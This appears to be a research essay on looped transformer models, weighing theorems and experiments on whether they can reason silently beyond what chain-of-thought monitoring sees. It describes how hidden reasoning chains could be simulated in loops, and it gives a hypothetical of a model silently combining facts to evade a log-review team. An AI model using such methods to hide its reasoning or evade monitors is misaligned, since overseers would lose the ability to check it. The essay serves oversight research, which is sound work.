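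A single layer can do some things across the whole input, such as counting, so it isn't obvious that the model needs these rounds. The argument that it does is indirect. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which are those that a circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. Most complexity theorists believe that no such circuit can follow the cups through arbitrarily many shuffles, but nobody has proved it.

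Making the model wider hardly helps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a fixed-depth transformer stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even if its width grows polynomially with input length. They also trained ordinary transformers on a version of the cup problem and recorded the longest sequence of shuffles each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven shuffles. These models had no loops, so the experiment shows the value of depth in general.

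### What loops add

A looped model can run more loops on longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a model with one fixed set of weights can track the cups through any number of shuffles $n$ if the number of loops grows in proportion to $\log n$. Such a model can also recognize any regular language, which is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading one symbol at a time. A looped model can also decide whether a graph contains a path from one point to another, a simple stand-in for multi-step inference.

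The method for graphs works by doubling. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if there is a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges from point $i$ to point $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff B_\ell(i,k)\text{ and }B_\ell(k,j)\text{ for some }k.$$

A path of eight edges consists of two paths of four, so each loop doubles the reach, and ten loops cover paths of 1,024 edges. The construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the input, or a million for a graph of 100 points, to give the model the space it needs to check every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$.

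Zhu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a graph whose edges are partly in the prompt and partly in the model's weights. The loop state contains a table $R_i$ that records, for every pair of points, whether the model has found a path between them. Each loop updates it by

$$R_{i+1}=R_i\lor R_i^2\lor A,$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $R_i^2$ joins pairs of known paths end to end, and $A$ contains the edges stored in the weights. If no connected pair is more than $D$ edges apart, with $D$ at least 1, the model needs $1+\lceil\log_2 D\rceil$ loops. For $D=1{,}000$ this gives 11. By their comparison, the number of sequential steps grows in proportion to $D$ for reasoning in the style of Coconut and to $n^2$ for written reasoning.

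The network in this proof differs from Ouro. Its tokens can all attend to one another, while Ouro's can only attend to earlier ones. It rounds every number in the state to 0 or 1 instead of normalising the state. It receives the graph as columns of a connection table. Its state must be twice as wide as the number of points in the graph, so a state as wide as Ouro-1.4B's would cover 1,024 points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge these restrictions and say that the theorem does not by itself explain Ouro's results.

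The loop states in these proofs record which points are connected, for all pairs at once, but not the route between them, so they would not resemble a written search even if someone could read them perfectly.

Looped models also have limited expressive capacity. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a logarithmic number of loops is probably not enough to compute the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, or to decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent. In practice, Ouro runs four loops regardless of prompt length. A looped model with a fixed loop count is a fixed-depth transformer, so it has the same theoretical limit as any other.

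### Loops compared with written steps

Writing out a chain of thought also gets around the limit on depth, because the model starts again at its first layer after each token. But looping often takes fewer steps. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions, so a model that writes down each result needs seven steps. A looped model can do four of the additions at the same time, then two, then one, so it needs only three loops.

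Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, turn this into a theorem. The number of written steps that a calculation requires grows with its size (how many intermediate results it has), while the number of loops grows with its depth (the longest chain of results that depend on one another). Let $\mathsf{TC}^k$ be the class of problems solvable by circuits like those above, but with depth proportional to $\log^k n$. For inputs of length $n$,

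$$\mathrm{Loop}[\log^k n]=\mathsf{TC}^k,\qquad \mathrm{CoT}[\log^k n]\subseteq\mathsf{TC}^{k-1}.$$

With the same number of steps, then, loops can solve everything that written reasoning can, and probably more. (The "probably" is there because nobody has proved that these classes differ.)

Xu and Sato also trained small models on four tasks. The first is a version of the cup problem with 64 moves, and the last is to find the minimum cost of turning one string into another.

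| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composing 64 moves | 0.8% | 100.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Graph connectivity | 95.8% | 99.0% | 81.4% | 100.0% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4% | 99.7% | 47.6% | 82.5% |
| Edit distance | 72.9% | 90.7% | 80.9% | 94.8% |

With 64 moves, the looped model scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six, and $\log_2 64$ is six. But the comparison counts steps rather than computation. Each loop recomputes every position in the input, while a written step computes one new position and reads the others from the KV cache. The proofs also allow a different and larger model for each input length.

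In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) connect loops to written reasoning more directly by proving that $T$ loops can simulate $T$ steps of chain-of-thought. A model could therefore do all the reasoning it would have written without writing any of it, which sounds alarming for an overseer. Their proof adds $T$ dummy tokens to the prompt. In each loop, the model works out the next token of the chain, puts its vector in the next dummy position and leaves the earlier positions unchanged. The looped model needs only a few more layers and attention heads than the model it imitates, and a slightly wider state.

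The theorem's construction uses one loop and one dummy token per written token, so hiding a 500-token chain would take 500 loops and 500 dummy tokens. Ouro's four loops could hide four tokens this way. The simulated chain would also be fairly easy to read, because each dummy position ends up with the vector of an ordinary token. The construction shows that hiding a chain is possible, but a trained model has no particular reason to use it, and a model that found a more compressed method might be harder to read.

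Written reasoning can also run randomised algorithms, because the software picks each written token at random from a distribution. To estimate how many solutions a logical formula has, for example, a model can write out random candidates, check them and extrapolate from the share that succeed. A looped model is deterministic between one token and the next. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can approximate some counts that no looped model can approximate silently in any reasonable number of loops, provided that randomised methods are more powerful than deterministic ones for such counting problems. When they had models sample colourings of a graph, the model that wrote its steps came closer to sampling all valid colourings equally often, while the looped model favoured a small subset.

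Huginn doesn't fit their definition exactly, because its loop starts from random noise, but it is designed to reach the same final state whatever the noise. In any case, this result gives an overseer little reassurance, because a plan to deceive someone is unlikely to depend on counting the solutions to a formula.

### Equal depth with and without shared weights

Premise 1 compares a looped model with an ordinary one of equal depth. None of these theorems supports it, because they compare looped models with models of fixed depth or with models that write out a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, at equal depth, a looped transformer is a special case of an ordinary one in which the layers repeat.

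In their constructions, repeating the layers takes more depth. The looped model that recognises regular languages uses $8\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+9$ layer applications. If the layers can differ, $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$ are enough, because each layer can have its position in the stack built in, whereas a shared block has to compute its position. For 64 symbols, this is 57 layers against 29. A shallower looped construction may exist, so this doesn't prove that loops need more depth, but it gives no reason to think they need less.

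### What training finds

An ordinary network can represent a looped solution by holding several copies of the same weights, but it has to learn each copy separately during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that sharing weights makes some tasks easier to learn because there are far fewer possibilities to search.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with arithmetic expressions modulo 23, written with the operators first, so that "+ * a b c" means $(a\times b)+c$. They trained the models on expressions with up to 10, 16 or 24 operations and tested them on the longest. The models had to give the answer immediately. All the networks in this table have an unrolled depth of 12.

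| Layers × loops | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 (no looping) | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

The 12-layer network could have scored 92.2% at 24 operations by learning the same three layers four times, but it scored 34.8%. This is good evidence for premise 1, provided that "can learn" means "does learn with this data and this training procedure".

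Looping alone wasn't enough, though. Six layers looped twice scored about the same as twelve separate layers on the hardest expressions and six points worse on the middle ones. Two layers looped six times also did worse than three looped four times, so reusing layers more isn't always better. The figures are the best of three training runs, and Zhu and colleagues do not report the spread. The comparison would change considerably if the twelve-layer network trained well on a fourth run.

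Their other test used questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Bob?", but with three relations to follow instead of two. Six layers looped four times learned to answer from fewer examples than 24 separate layers did. With two loops, the six-layer model did worse than the 24-layer network when trained on 100,000 questions, but better when trained on more. Zhu and colleagues warn that these results may understate the 24-layer network's ability. At one training-set size it did no better than an ordinary six-layer model, which they attribute to randomness or insufficient tuning.

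Ordinary networks had no such trouble on the tasks that Saunshi and colleagues chose. One layer looped 12 times added 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, and 12 separate layers scored 100%. In another task, the model had to find the previous occurrence of a letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this up to 32 times. One layer looped six times scored 99.5%, compared with 99.6% for six separate layers. On synthetic word problems, one layer looped eight times and eight separate layers both scored 73.2%. Looping saved many parameters on all three tasks, but the looped models learned nothing that ordinary models of equal depth couldn't.

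### Storing facts and combining them

Saunshi and colleagues also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text. The largest had 24 separate layers and about a billion parameters, and the looped models reached the same depth by repeating a smaller block. Lower perplexity is better. The other columns show average scores on groups of tests. The "reasoning primitives" are four tasks meant to test only reasoning skill.

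| Layers × loops | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Mathematical word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 × 3 | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6 × 4 | 8.42 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Models that reused their layers more did better on the reasoning primitives but worse at recalling facts and predicting text. If "expressive capacity" covers everything a model has learned to do, looping raises it for some tasks and lowers it for others.

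The loss of factual recall is expected if memory depends on the number of parameters. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of up to 500,000 people. Each biography gave a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer, about 47.6 bits in total. The models stored roughly 2 bits per parameter, whether they ran once or looped four times. If the same ratio holds for larger models, a 24-layer block looped four times can store only about a quarter as much as 96 separate layers.

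Zhu and colleagues see the same division in Ouro's MMLU results. From one loop to four, its score rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics but only from 36% to 39% on global facts. Some other subjects fit the division less well. The score in high-school government and politics, which depends heavily on memory, rose from 39% to 80%, while abstract algebra rose from 27% to 36%. This comparison also uses different depths, so it provides little evidence for or against premise 1.

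The strongest evidence for premise 1 comes from Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026). *Loop, Think, & Generalize* illustrates the problem using the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that answers immediately has to look up the performer, John Lennon, in its earlier layers and then his spouse, Yoko Ono, in its later layers. If only the earlier layers store the fact about his spouse, the model can't reach it after finding the performer. A looped model runs the same layers again, so the fact is available on the second pass.

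To test this, Kohli and colleagues invented 40,000 facts linking 2,000 entities and trained small models on all of them, along with about 274,000 questions that each combined two facts. They held 5% of the facts out of these questions, then tested the models on questions that combined only the held-out facts. A model with four layers looped twice learned to answer these after about 7,000 passes through the training data. A model with eight separate layers got none right, however long it trained.

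To find the cause, Kohli and colleagues applied the output head to both models' internal states. On the new questions, the eight-layer model often found the intermediate entity, the equivalent of John Lennon, but failed at the second step because training had never required it to store the facts needed for that step in its later layers.

So a looped model can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, in a setting where an ordinary model of equal depth can't. But larger ordinary models can combine some facts this way. In Merin's experiment with capital cities, Qwen2.5-7B worked out the country without writing it and then used it. Its training text presumably covers well-known countries in many combinations, which would favor storing such facts at several depths. The advantage of looping should therefore be largest for obscure facts that the training text never combines. No experiment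 has yet tested this by training looped and ordinary models of equal depth at a realistic scale.

### Whether silent steps leave a trace

Premise 2 is true of text but not of loop states. Kohli and colleagues' looped model also had a readable intermediate entity, which appeared before the answer.

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied this more closely in two kinds of small looped model that had to follow a chain of relations from one entity to the next. They trained the models on inputs of at most 12 tokens and supervised only the final answers. In the first kind, a re-read loop that runs more times on longer inputs, the current entity is always at the position where the answer will appear. A readout at that position gave the right entity after every loop, even on inputs of 15 tokens. In the second kind, a carry loop, the entities appear one after another along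 the input, each at the position of the relation that leads to it.

Liang and colleagues also took chains of 14 relations and replaced the carry model's state at the fifth position with the state from a chain with a different starting point. In 73% of cases, the final answer changed to the one the replacement implied. These models therefore used the intermediate results that the readout showed.

But a readout of which relation each token stands for doesn't show an overseer whether the model has already used that relation. In the re-read model, Liang and colleagues found a direction in the state that separates relations the model has yet to use from those it has already used. When they gave the 14th relation in a chain the state of a used one, the model took the correct step in only 9% of cases. Adding the direction back restored this to 94%, while adding a random direction of the same size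 had no effect.

These models are easy to study because every entity is a single token and the researchers know the correct chain in advance. Even so, Liang and colleagues found that the models sometimes reached the right answer by shortcuts, without representing every intermediate step. An overseer who expected a complete chain would have missed these cases.

### From capacity to monitoring

For premise 3 to hold, the extra capacity has to cover reasoning that an overseer cares about. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning takes $k$ steps in sequence, and that between two tokens an ordinary model can do $c_{\text{ord}}$ of them and a looped model of equal depth $c_{\text{loop}}$. Looping then makes a difference only when

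$$c_{\text{ord}}<k\le c_{\text{loop}}.$$

Both models can do reasoning below the lower limit silently, and both have to write out reasoning above the higher one. In Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic task, expressions with 24 operations fall between the two limits. Expressions with 10 operations fall below both, since every network of that depth handles them well.

Looped models might also be able to reason silently about how to deceive an overseer in cases where ordinary models can't. Suppose a model learned from one document that a team reviews a company's logs, and from another that this team doesn't work at weekends. If the training text never combines facts about the team, Kohli and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary model would have to write something down to connect the two, while a looped model might connect them silently.

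But an agent usually gets this sort of information from its prompt, its files or the output of its tools, and the case for a looped model having an advantage there is much weaker. The problem Kohli and colleagues found in ordinary models involves facts stored in the weights of particular layers, whereas any layer can access the prompt through attention. When Saunshi and colleagues had models follow 32 links through a given text, the ordinary model did as well as the looped one at equal depth. Among their language models, the ordinary one was better than the looped one at answering questions about a given text. The results on reasoning primitives are the main evidence for a looped advantage.

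A model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. Datta and colleagues found that models often write hundreds of tokens after their answer has stopped changing. An overseer shouldn't rely too much on this behaviour, because further training could remove it. Monitoring is more dependable when a model can't do the task without writing, and greater capacity for silent reasoning reduces the number of such tasks, even if the model's behaviour stays the same for now.

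But this is true of any change that lets a model do more between tokens, including making an ordinary model larger, as Raschka notes. The commenter's argument applies specifically to looping only if, on the kinds of reasoning that matter to an overseer, looped models can do more without writing it out than ordinary models of equal depth. So far, the evidence for such an advantage comes mostly from tests on synthetic arithmetic and invented facts.

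Most of the equal-depth experiments made the models answer immediately, so the results can't show which model would have written out its reasoning if allowed. For a better test, researchers could train a looped model and an ordinary model of equal depth on the same text, and not limit how much either writes. They could then give each model a main task and an incentive to pursue a forbidden side goal that takes several steps to work out. If the looped model reached the side goal more often without mentioning it, that would support premise 3.

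## The weight-tying reply

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* replies that a looped model may be slightly easier to monitor than an ordinary model of equal depth, because tied weights constrain what it can express. A related claim is that researchers have only one block to analyze in a looped model, rather than the several in an ordinary model of the same depth.

The claim about capacity is a theorem, though some looped models don't meet its conditions. The claim about mechanism depends on whether the block does the same work on each loop, and the evidence on that is mixed.

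### Why the deeper network can always imitate the loop

Let $g_\theta$ be a transformer layer with weights $\theta$, and let the looped block consist of 32 such layers with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{32}$. Running it twice computes

$$F_{\text{loop}}=(g_{\theta_{32}}\circ\cdots\circ g_{\theta_1})\circ(g_{\theta_{32}}\circ\cdots\circ g_{\theta_1}),$$

where $\circ$ means that the function on the right runs first. An ordinary network of the same width with 64 separate layers computes

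$$F_{\text{untied}}=g_{\phi_{64}}\circ\cdots\circ g_{\phi_1}.$$

If $\phi_i=\phi_{i+32}=\theta_i$ for every $i$ from 1 to 32, the two formulas are identical. Since this works for any choice of $\theta$, the untied network can compute every function that the looped one can. This remains true with attention, because the looped model keeps separate keys and values for each loop, just as the untied one does for each layer.

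The converse is false. Suppose the state is a single number and each layer multiplies it by a weight. Two separate layers with weights 1 and −1 turn $x$ into $-x$. A single layer with weight $a$, run twice, gives $a^2x$, and no real number $a$ has $a^2=-1$. But if the state is two numbers, a layer can rotate it by 90 degrees, and running that layer twice reverses the state's sign. Extra width can therefore recover some of the functions that tying rules out, which is why the theorem compares networks of equal width.

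The order of the repetitions makes no difference to the proof. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) distinguishes between repeating the whole stack, which for two blocks A and B gives ABAB, and repeating each block before moving on to the next, which gives AABB. Both orders use the same weights equally often. They generally compute different functions, but four separate blocks can imitate either.

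### Where the proof stops

The untied network needs the same auxiliary operations as the looped one. For example, Ouro normalises its state at the end of every loop, so its untied version has to normalise at the same depths. This condition is minor, and three others matter more.

If a looped model never runs more than $T$ loops, an ordinary network with $T$ copies of the block can match it, provided the network can also stop after any copy. Ouro runs four loops, so 96 separate layers are enough, though an operator who later raised the loop count would need a deeper network for the comparison. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped models run more loops on longer inputs, without an upper limit, so no single network of fixed depth contains all of their computations.

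The proof also assumes that each layer receives only the output of the previous one. In a re-read loop, every pass takes in the encoded prompt $e$ again. To imitate this, an ordinary stack would have to carry $e$ along beside the changing state:

$$(h_t,e)\longmapsto(R(e,h_t),e).$$

That could take a state twice as wide. The proof also works if the untied network has direct connections from the prelude to each copy of the block. Without the extra width or these connections, a plain stack of the same depth may not be able to compute every function that a looped model like Huginn can.

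Finally, the theorem does not apply when the models have equally many parameters, because the ordinary one is then the shallower network.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Two networks of equal width and depth use the same computation per token, because running a repeated layer takes as much computation as running a new one. But a developer could also use the same computation to build a wider network instead of a deeper one. The table shows what each comparison implies for a 32-layer block run twice.

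| Held equal | Ordinary model | How the looped model differs | More room for unwritten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 32 layers | Twice the depth, about twice the computation | Looped |
| Depth and width | 64 layers | Half the layer weights | Ordinary in principle, though training may not find it |
| Computation, spent on depth | 64 layers | Half the layer weights | As in the row above |
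| Computation, spent on width | 32 layers, about 1.4 times as wide | Half the layer weights, twice the depth | Probably looped |

The last row follows because a layer's weights grow with the square of its width, so making a layer 1.4 times as wide roughly doubles both its weights and its computation. The looped model probably has the advantage in that comparison, since extra width helped little on sequential tasks in Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments.

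At predicting text, a looped model falls between the two extremes. *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) cites a scaling study by Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis, which estimates the value of a repeated block with an exponent of 0.46. For two loops, this gives a multiplier of $2^{0.46}\approx1.38$, which also appears in a speculative passage quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. A block run twice thus does about as well as one with 1.38 times the parameters, whereas two separate blocks have twice the parameters. These figures are for prediction error on text, which depends heavily on stored facts. Saunshi and colleagues found that looping hurt recall but helped with their reasoning primitives, so the multiplier may be too low for reasoning.

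Viakhirev and colleagues also show how easily a comparison can favour one side. They trained small models with the same total depth but different numbers of layers and loops, then ran them for more loops than in training. If a 6-layer model trained with four loops and a 24-layer model trained with one both run for eight loops, the first runs twice as many loops as in training and the second eight times as many. The second also uses four times as much computation as the first. When every model instead ran for the same multiple of its trained loop count, which also equalises computation, the advantage of looping disappeared on Boolean circuits and shrank on a pointer-following task.

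The positions in the September 2026 discussion largely fit the table. The post's author told a reader that they saw no reason to worry more about a looped model than about an ordinary one with the same maximum hidden depth, but that looped models concerned them more overall because their depth may be easier to increase. A commenter who had worked with Huginn considered looped models more interpretable than ordinary models of equal depth, but less interpretable than ordinary models with the same number of parameters. The commenter gave a different reason, which was that a model that may have to stop after any loop must keep its intermediate states in a form it can turn into words.

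The guess that the tied model is easier to monitor also assumes that some of the functions tying rules out involve reasoning an overseer cares about. The containment proof does not establish this. Zhu and colleagues' work with invented biographies suggests that much of what a looped model loses is capacity to store facts, and storing fewer facts does not make a model easier to monitor.

### Why fewer functions can be easier to learn

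The theorem says that the best untied network is at least as good as the best looped one. Training doesn't search through all the networks and pick the best. It starts from random weights and improves them in small steps, and tying changes those steps. If $L$ is the training error, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi_i}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi_{i+32}},$$

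with both terms on the right taken at $\phi_i=\phi_{i+32}=\theta_i$. Whatever a layer learns from its place in one loop immediately becomes available in the other, which should favour solutions that repeat one operation many times.

One commenter on the Astra post could not find anyone claiming that this bias matters in practice. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic results had suggested that it does for one synthetic task, and Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) now make the claim for another in *Inside the Loop*. Their models read the links of a 16-point cycle in shuffled order and had to name the point a given number of steps from a starting point. The models were trained on 1 to 15 steps, without supervision on the points in between. A run counted as solving the task if it got at least 80% of answers right for every number of steps.

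The experiment compared a four-layer block looped eight times (3.2 million parameters) with 32 separate layers (25.7 million). Each model took about 329 minutes to train on the same hardware. The table shows how many of five runs solved the task.

| Learning rate | 4 layers × 8 loops | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |

The untied network failed completely at the highest learning rate but nearly caught up with the looped model at the middle rate, so it can both represent a solution and find one. It also solved the task in two of five runs at the highest rate when Sesodia and colleagues added an error signal after layers 8, 16 and 24. The looped model worked over a wider range of learning rates and learned somewhat faster at the middle rate (45,000 training steps on average, against 55,000). Tying may not account for all of this advantage,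 because the looped model also had a learned vector marking each loop and a different initialisation.

On cycles of 32 points, the looped model learned chains of 6, 0 and 1 steps in three runs, while the untied model learned chains of 1 step in each. The looped model did better in only one run, which is weak evidence that it has an advantage on longer chains.

The number of loops mattered too. At the highest learning rate, no model with fewer than three loops ever solved the 16-point task, including one with 16 layers looped twice, which also had a depth of 32. The block in the online discussion's example runs only twice, so Sesodia and colleagues give no reason to think that such a model would learn hidden multi-step reasoning more easily than one with 64 separate layers.

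### Whether the block repeats itself

If each loop does the same kind of work, researchers can analyse a looped block once and apply the result to every pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by examining the loops of Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, a 770-million-parameter Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to a looped one.

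They first asked whether the models reach a fixed point, a state that the block returns unchanged. Let the block be $S=B_k\circ\cdots\circ B_1$ and suppose $S(X)=X$. The state after the first layer is $Y=B_1(X)$. Starting from $Y$ and going once round the loop gives

$$B_1\circ B_k\circ\cdots\circ B_2(Y)=B_1(S(X))=B_1(X)=Y.$$

So $Y$ also comes back unchanged, as does the state after every other layer. Within each loop, the state can still move from layer to layer, following the same cycle of points each time. Blayney and colleagues also prove that a layer's attention pattern changes between loops by at most a bounded multiple of the change in its input, so the attention settles as the state does.

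Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama quickly settled into such cycles on school mathematics problems, but Ouro-1.4B kept drifting even after 128 loops. Olszowiec and colleagues use a looser measure, which counts a token as settled if the last changes to its state are less than a quarter the size of the first ones. By this measure, 98% to 100% of tokens settled in the re-read models, but only 10% to 19% did in Ouro-1.4B. In Ouro-2.6B, 93% to 96% settled, so the drift may be peculiar to the smaller model.

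Re-supplying the prompt seems to be one cause of stability. Blayney and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks were unstable in every design that didn't re-supply the prompt and stable in most designs that did. Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps was unstable in both cases.

They also looked for "stages of inference". In an ordinary transformer, some layers mix information widely across the text, middle layers tend to hold the representations most useful to probes, and the last layers refine the next-token prediction. To measure mixing, they computed how evenly each attention head spreads its attention over earlier positions, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (perfectly even).

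In most of the models, these stages recur in each loop. Ouro goes through stages like those of an ordinary Llama model on every pass, although it was trained as a looped model from the start. Parcae resembles a version of itself trained with one loop. In the converted Llama, the prelude and coda handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn is the exception, with a mixing pattern that matches no ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of. They attribute this to its repeated normalisation of the state, which suppresses the very large activations that usually drive the stages.

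So the two models researchers study most each lack one of the regularities. Ouro-1.4B has familiar stages but no fixed point, and the reverse is true of Huginn. Ouro's stages also drift when it runs for many more loops than in training. A controlled experiment suggests that the lack of stability causes this drift. Blayney and colleagues trained small Parcae-style models with up to 16 loops, fixing the factor by which the old state carries over to the next loop. With a factor of 0.25, the stages stayed the same up to 128 loops, but with a factor of 1, they drifted and prediction error rose.

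These regularities make an analyst's job easier, but perhaps less than they seem to. Once the state reaches a fixed point, further loops don't change it, so any reasoning must happen earlier, while it still differs from one loop to the next. The stages are also coarse, since two loops can spread their attention equally widely while retrieving different facts.

### Attention heads across loops

A transformer layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights that determine which earlier positions it reads. Researchers often explain ordinary models by assigning roles to heads, such as reading the previous token. In a looped model, the same head could have a different role in each loop, as researchers have found in looped image models.

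Olszowiec and colleagues tested whether attention heads keep their roles between loops in eight looped language models. They described each head in each loop with eight statistics about where it attends, then divided the distance between a head's statistics in different loops by the typical distance between two different heads. A ratio near 0 means the head keeps its role, and a ratio near 1 means it differs between loops about as much as two different heads typically differ from each other.

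The ratios ran from 0.02 in Rec-OLMo to 0.44 in Ouro-1.4B. About half of the movement was common to all heads, and removing it lowered Ouro-1.4B's ratio to 0.24. The remaining movement in Ouro and LoopUS was almost the same on every prompt, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. This makes analysis easier, because an analyst needs to work out a predictable adjustment in each loop only once.

Olszowiec and colleagues tested only heads in the last layer of each block, however, so heads elsewhere may behave differently. Even in that layer, a head can keep a stable role while the information it attends to changes greatly, because the head statistics describe only its style of attention. On questions about a passage that stated the answer, Ouro-1.4B's attention to the answer rose sixteenfold within two loops, from far below to about twice what it would be if attention were spread evenly.

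### Following a chain through the loops

The cycle task lets researchers check what each loop adds, because they know every intermediate point on the way to the answer. Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes to read these points and the answer from the state after every layer. In the four-layer model looped eight times, the points on a four-step walk became readable one after another, a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the 32-layer untied model that solved the task at the lower learning rate, the probes could not read any of the points in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate points and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30.

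This is the most direct support for the idea that a looped model can be easier to interpret than an untied one of equal depth. An observer could watch the walk progress in the looped model but would see very little in the untied one until just before the end. However, the untied model also developed a gradual sequence when it had error signals at intermediate layers, so tying is not the only way to get one.

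The looped model also used the information that the probes found. Sesodia and colleagues took two questions about the same cycle with different starting points and copied the model's state near the answer position from one question to the other. In two of three training runs, copying after the second loop or later always made the model finish the walk from the question that the state came from. In the third, copying always had this effect only after the sixth loop.

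Swapping states between different cycles worked less well. If the state recorded only the current point, the remaining loops should have continued from that point along the new cycle. This happened in only one of five training runs, so the copied state usually wasn't a simple record of the current point that the block could use on any cycle.

The model also did not always take one step per loop. With 16 loops available for eight steps, it took about one step per loop in two of three runs. In the third, it reached the answer without steps 2 to 7 ever becoming readable. With four loops, it took several steps in each. Reading the loop states with the model's own output head instead of trained probes revealed the whole chain in only one run for each loop count. These models have at most 26 million parameters and were trained only on this task, so it is an open question whether larger language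 models form such orderly chains.

### The same weights doing different work

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows directly that one block can do different things depending on its input state. Its small models also followed links in a graph, by running a two-layer block six or eight times. In the eight-loop models, some walks advanced mainly one point per loop and others mainly two. The six-loop models had to cover eight steps in six loops, so their pace was irregular.

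Wu and colleagues then froze a six-loop model's weights and trained a linear map $J$ to adjust the state before one extra loop:

$$h_{t+1}=F(J(h_t)).$$

The map acts on each position separately, so it cannot follow a link by itself. Without the map, the extra loop advanced one point in 48.2% of cases. One version of the map raised this to 99.6%, and another made the same frozen block advance two points in 98.2% of cases.

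To see how the block switches, they separated two parts of an attention head's output, $z=\alpha V$, where $\alpha$ is the pattern of attention over positions and $V$ is the content stored there. They took the attention patterns from a two-step run and put them into a one-step run, leaving the content alone. Two-step answers rose from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. So the state selects the operation largely by changing where the heads look. (These figures average three models that Wu and colleagues chose because they showed both speeds.)

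The effect also appeared in Ouro-2.6B. Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned it to track who holds a letter after one to four handovers, then trained a linear map on up to eight handovers. On 256 questions with eight handovers, the model got 251 right with the map and none without it. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads in the fourth loop from the runs with the map to the runs without it, the model got 248 right.

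A trained map could in principle have forced the block to do something it would never do by itself. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained some of the underlying models with an error signal only at the end and others with one for each step. With a map, the models trained step by step could advance one point in 100% of cases but two points in only 13.2%. For those trained on the final answer alone, the figures were 66.5% and 50.5%. The maps seem to select from operations the block has already learned. Supervising every step also gave the block a narrower range of operations, which should make it easier to analyse.

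These results are compatible with stable head roles. A head that always fetches the link leading out of the current point has one role, even though it reads a different link each time. But an analyst who knew only this role could not predict whether the next loop would advance one point or two. Even knowing the weights and the loop number would not be enough, because the answer also depends on the incoming state.

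In a cruder demonstration, Viakhirev and colleagues removed the normalisation between Ouro-2.6B's loops without changing any weights. On true-or-false Boolean circuits, accuracy at four loops fell from 64.2% to zero because the model's top token was no longer either of the two permitted answers. A linear probe could not recover the answer from the altered state either. This shows how closely the block's behaviour depends on the states it receives, but it reveals little about normal operation, since any network may fail on unfamiliar inputs.

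### Several functions in one block

Reusing weights can lead training to pack different functions into them. If a task requires an operation $A$ followed by a different operation $B$, an untied network can put $A$ in its first half and $B$ in its second, but a looped block has to contain both and use the right one on each pass.

Suppose part of the state is a marker $s$ that is 0 in the first loop and 1 in the second. The block could then contain two kinds of neuron,

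$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x-Ms)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{ReLU}(v^\top x-M(1-s)),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and $M$ is a large constant. The first kind can be active only in the first loop and the second kind only in the second. Each neuron still has one function, but the block has two, at the price of half its neurons being idle in each pass. To avoid this waste, training might instead find neurons that contribute to both operations, and these would be harder to explain.

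The looped models in Sesodia and colleagues' experiment explicitly mark each loop by adding a learned vector before it. Ouro needs no separate marker because its first loop starts from the vectors of the prompt's tokens, while later loops start from states that already predict the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that the early layers of Ouro's later loops move the state back out of this predictive form. The first loop's starting state isn't in that form, so the same layers compute something at least partly different in that loop.

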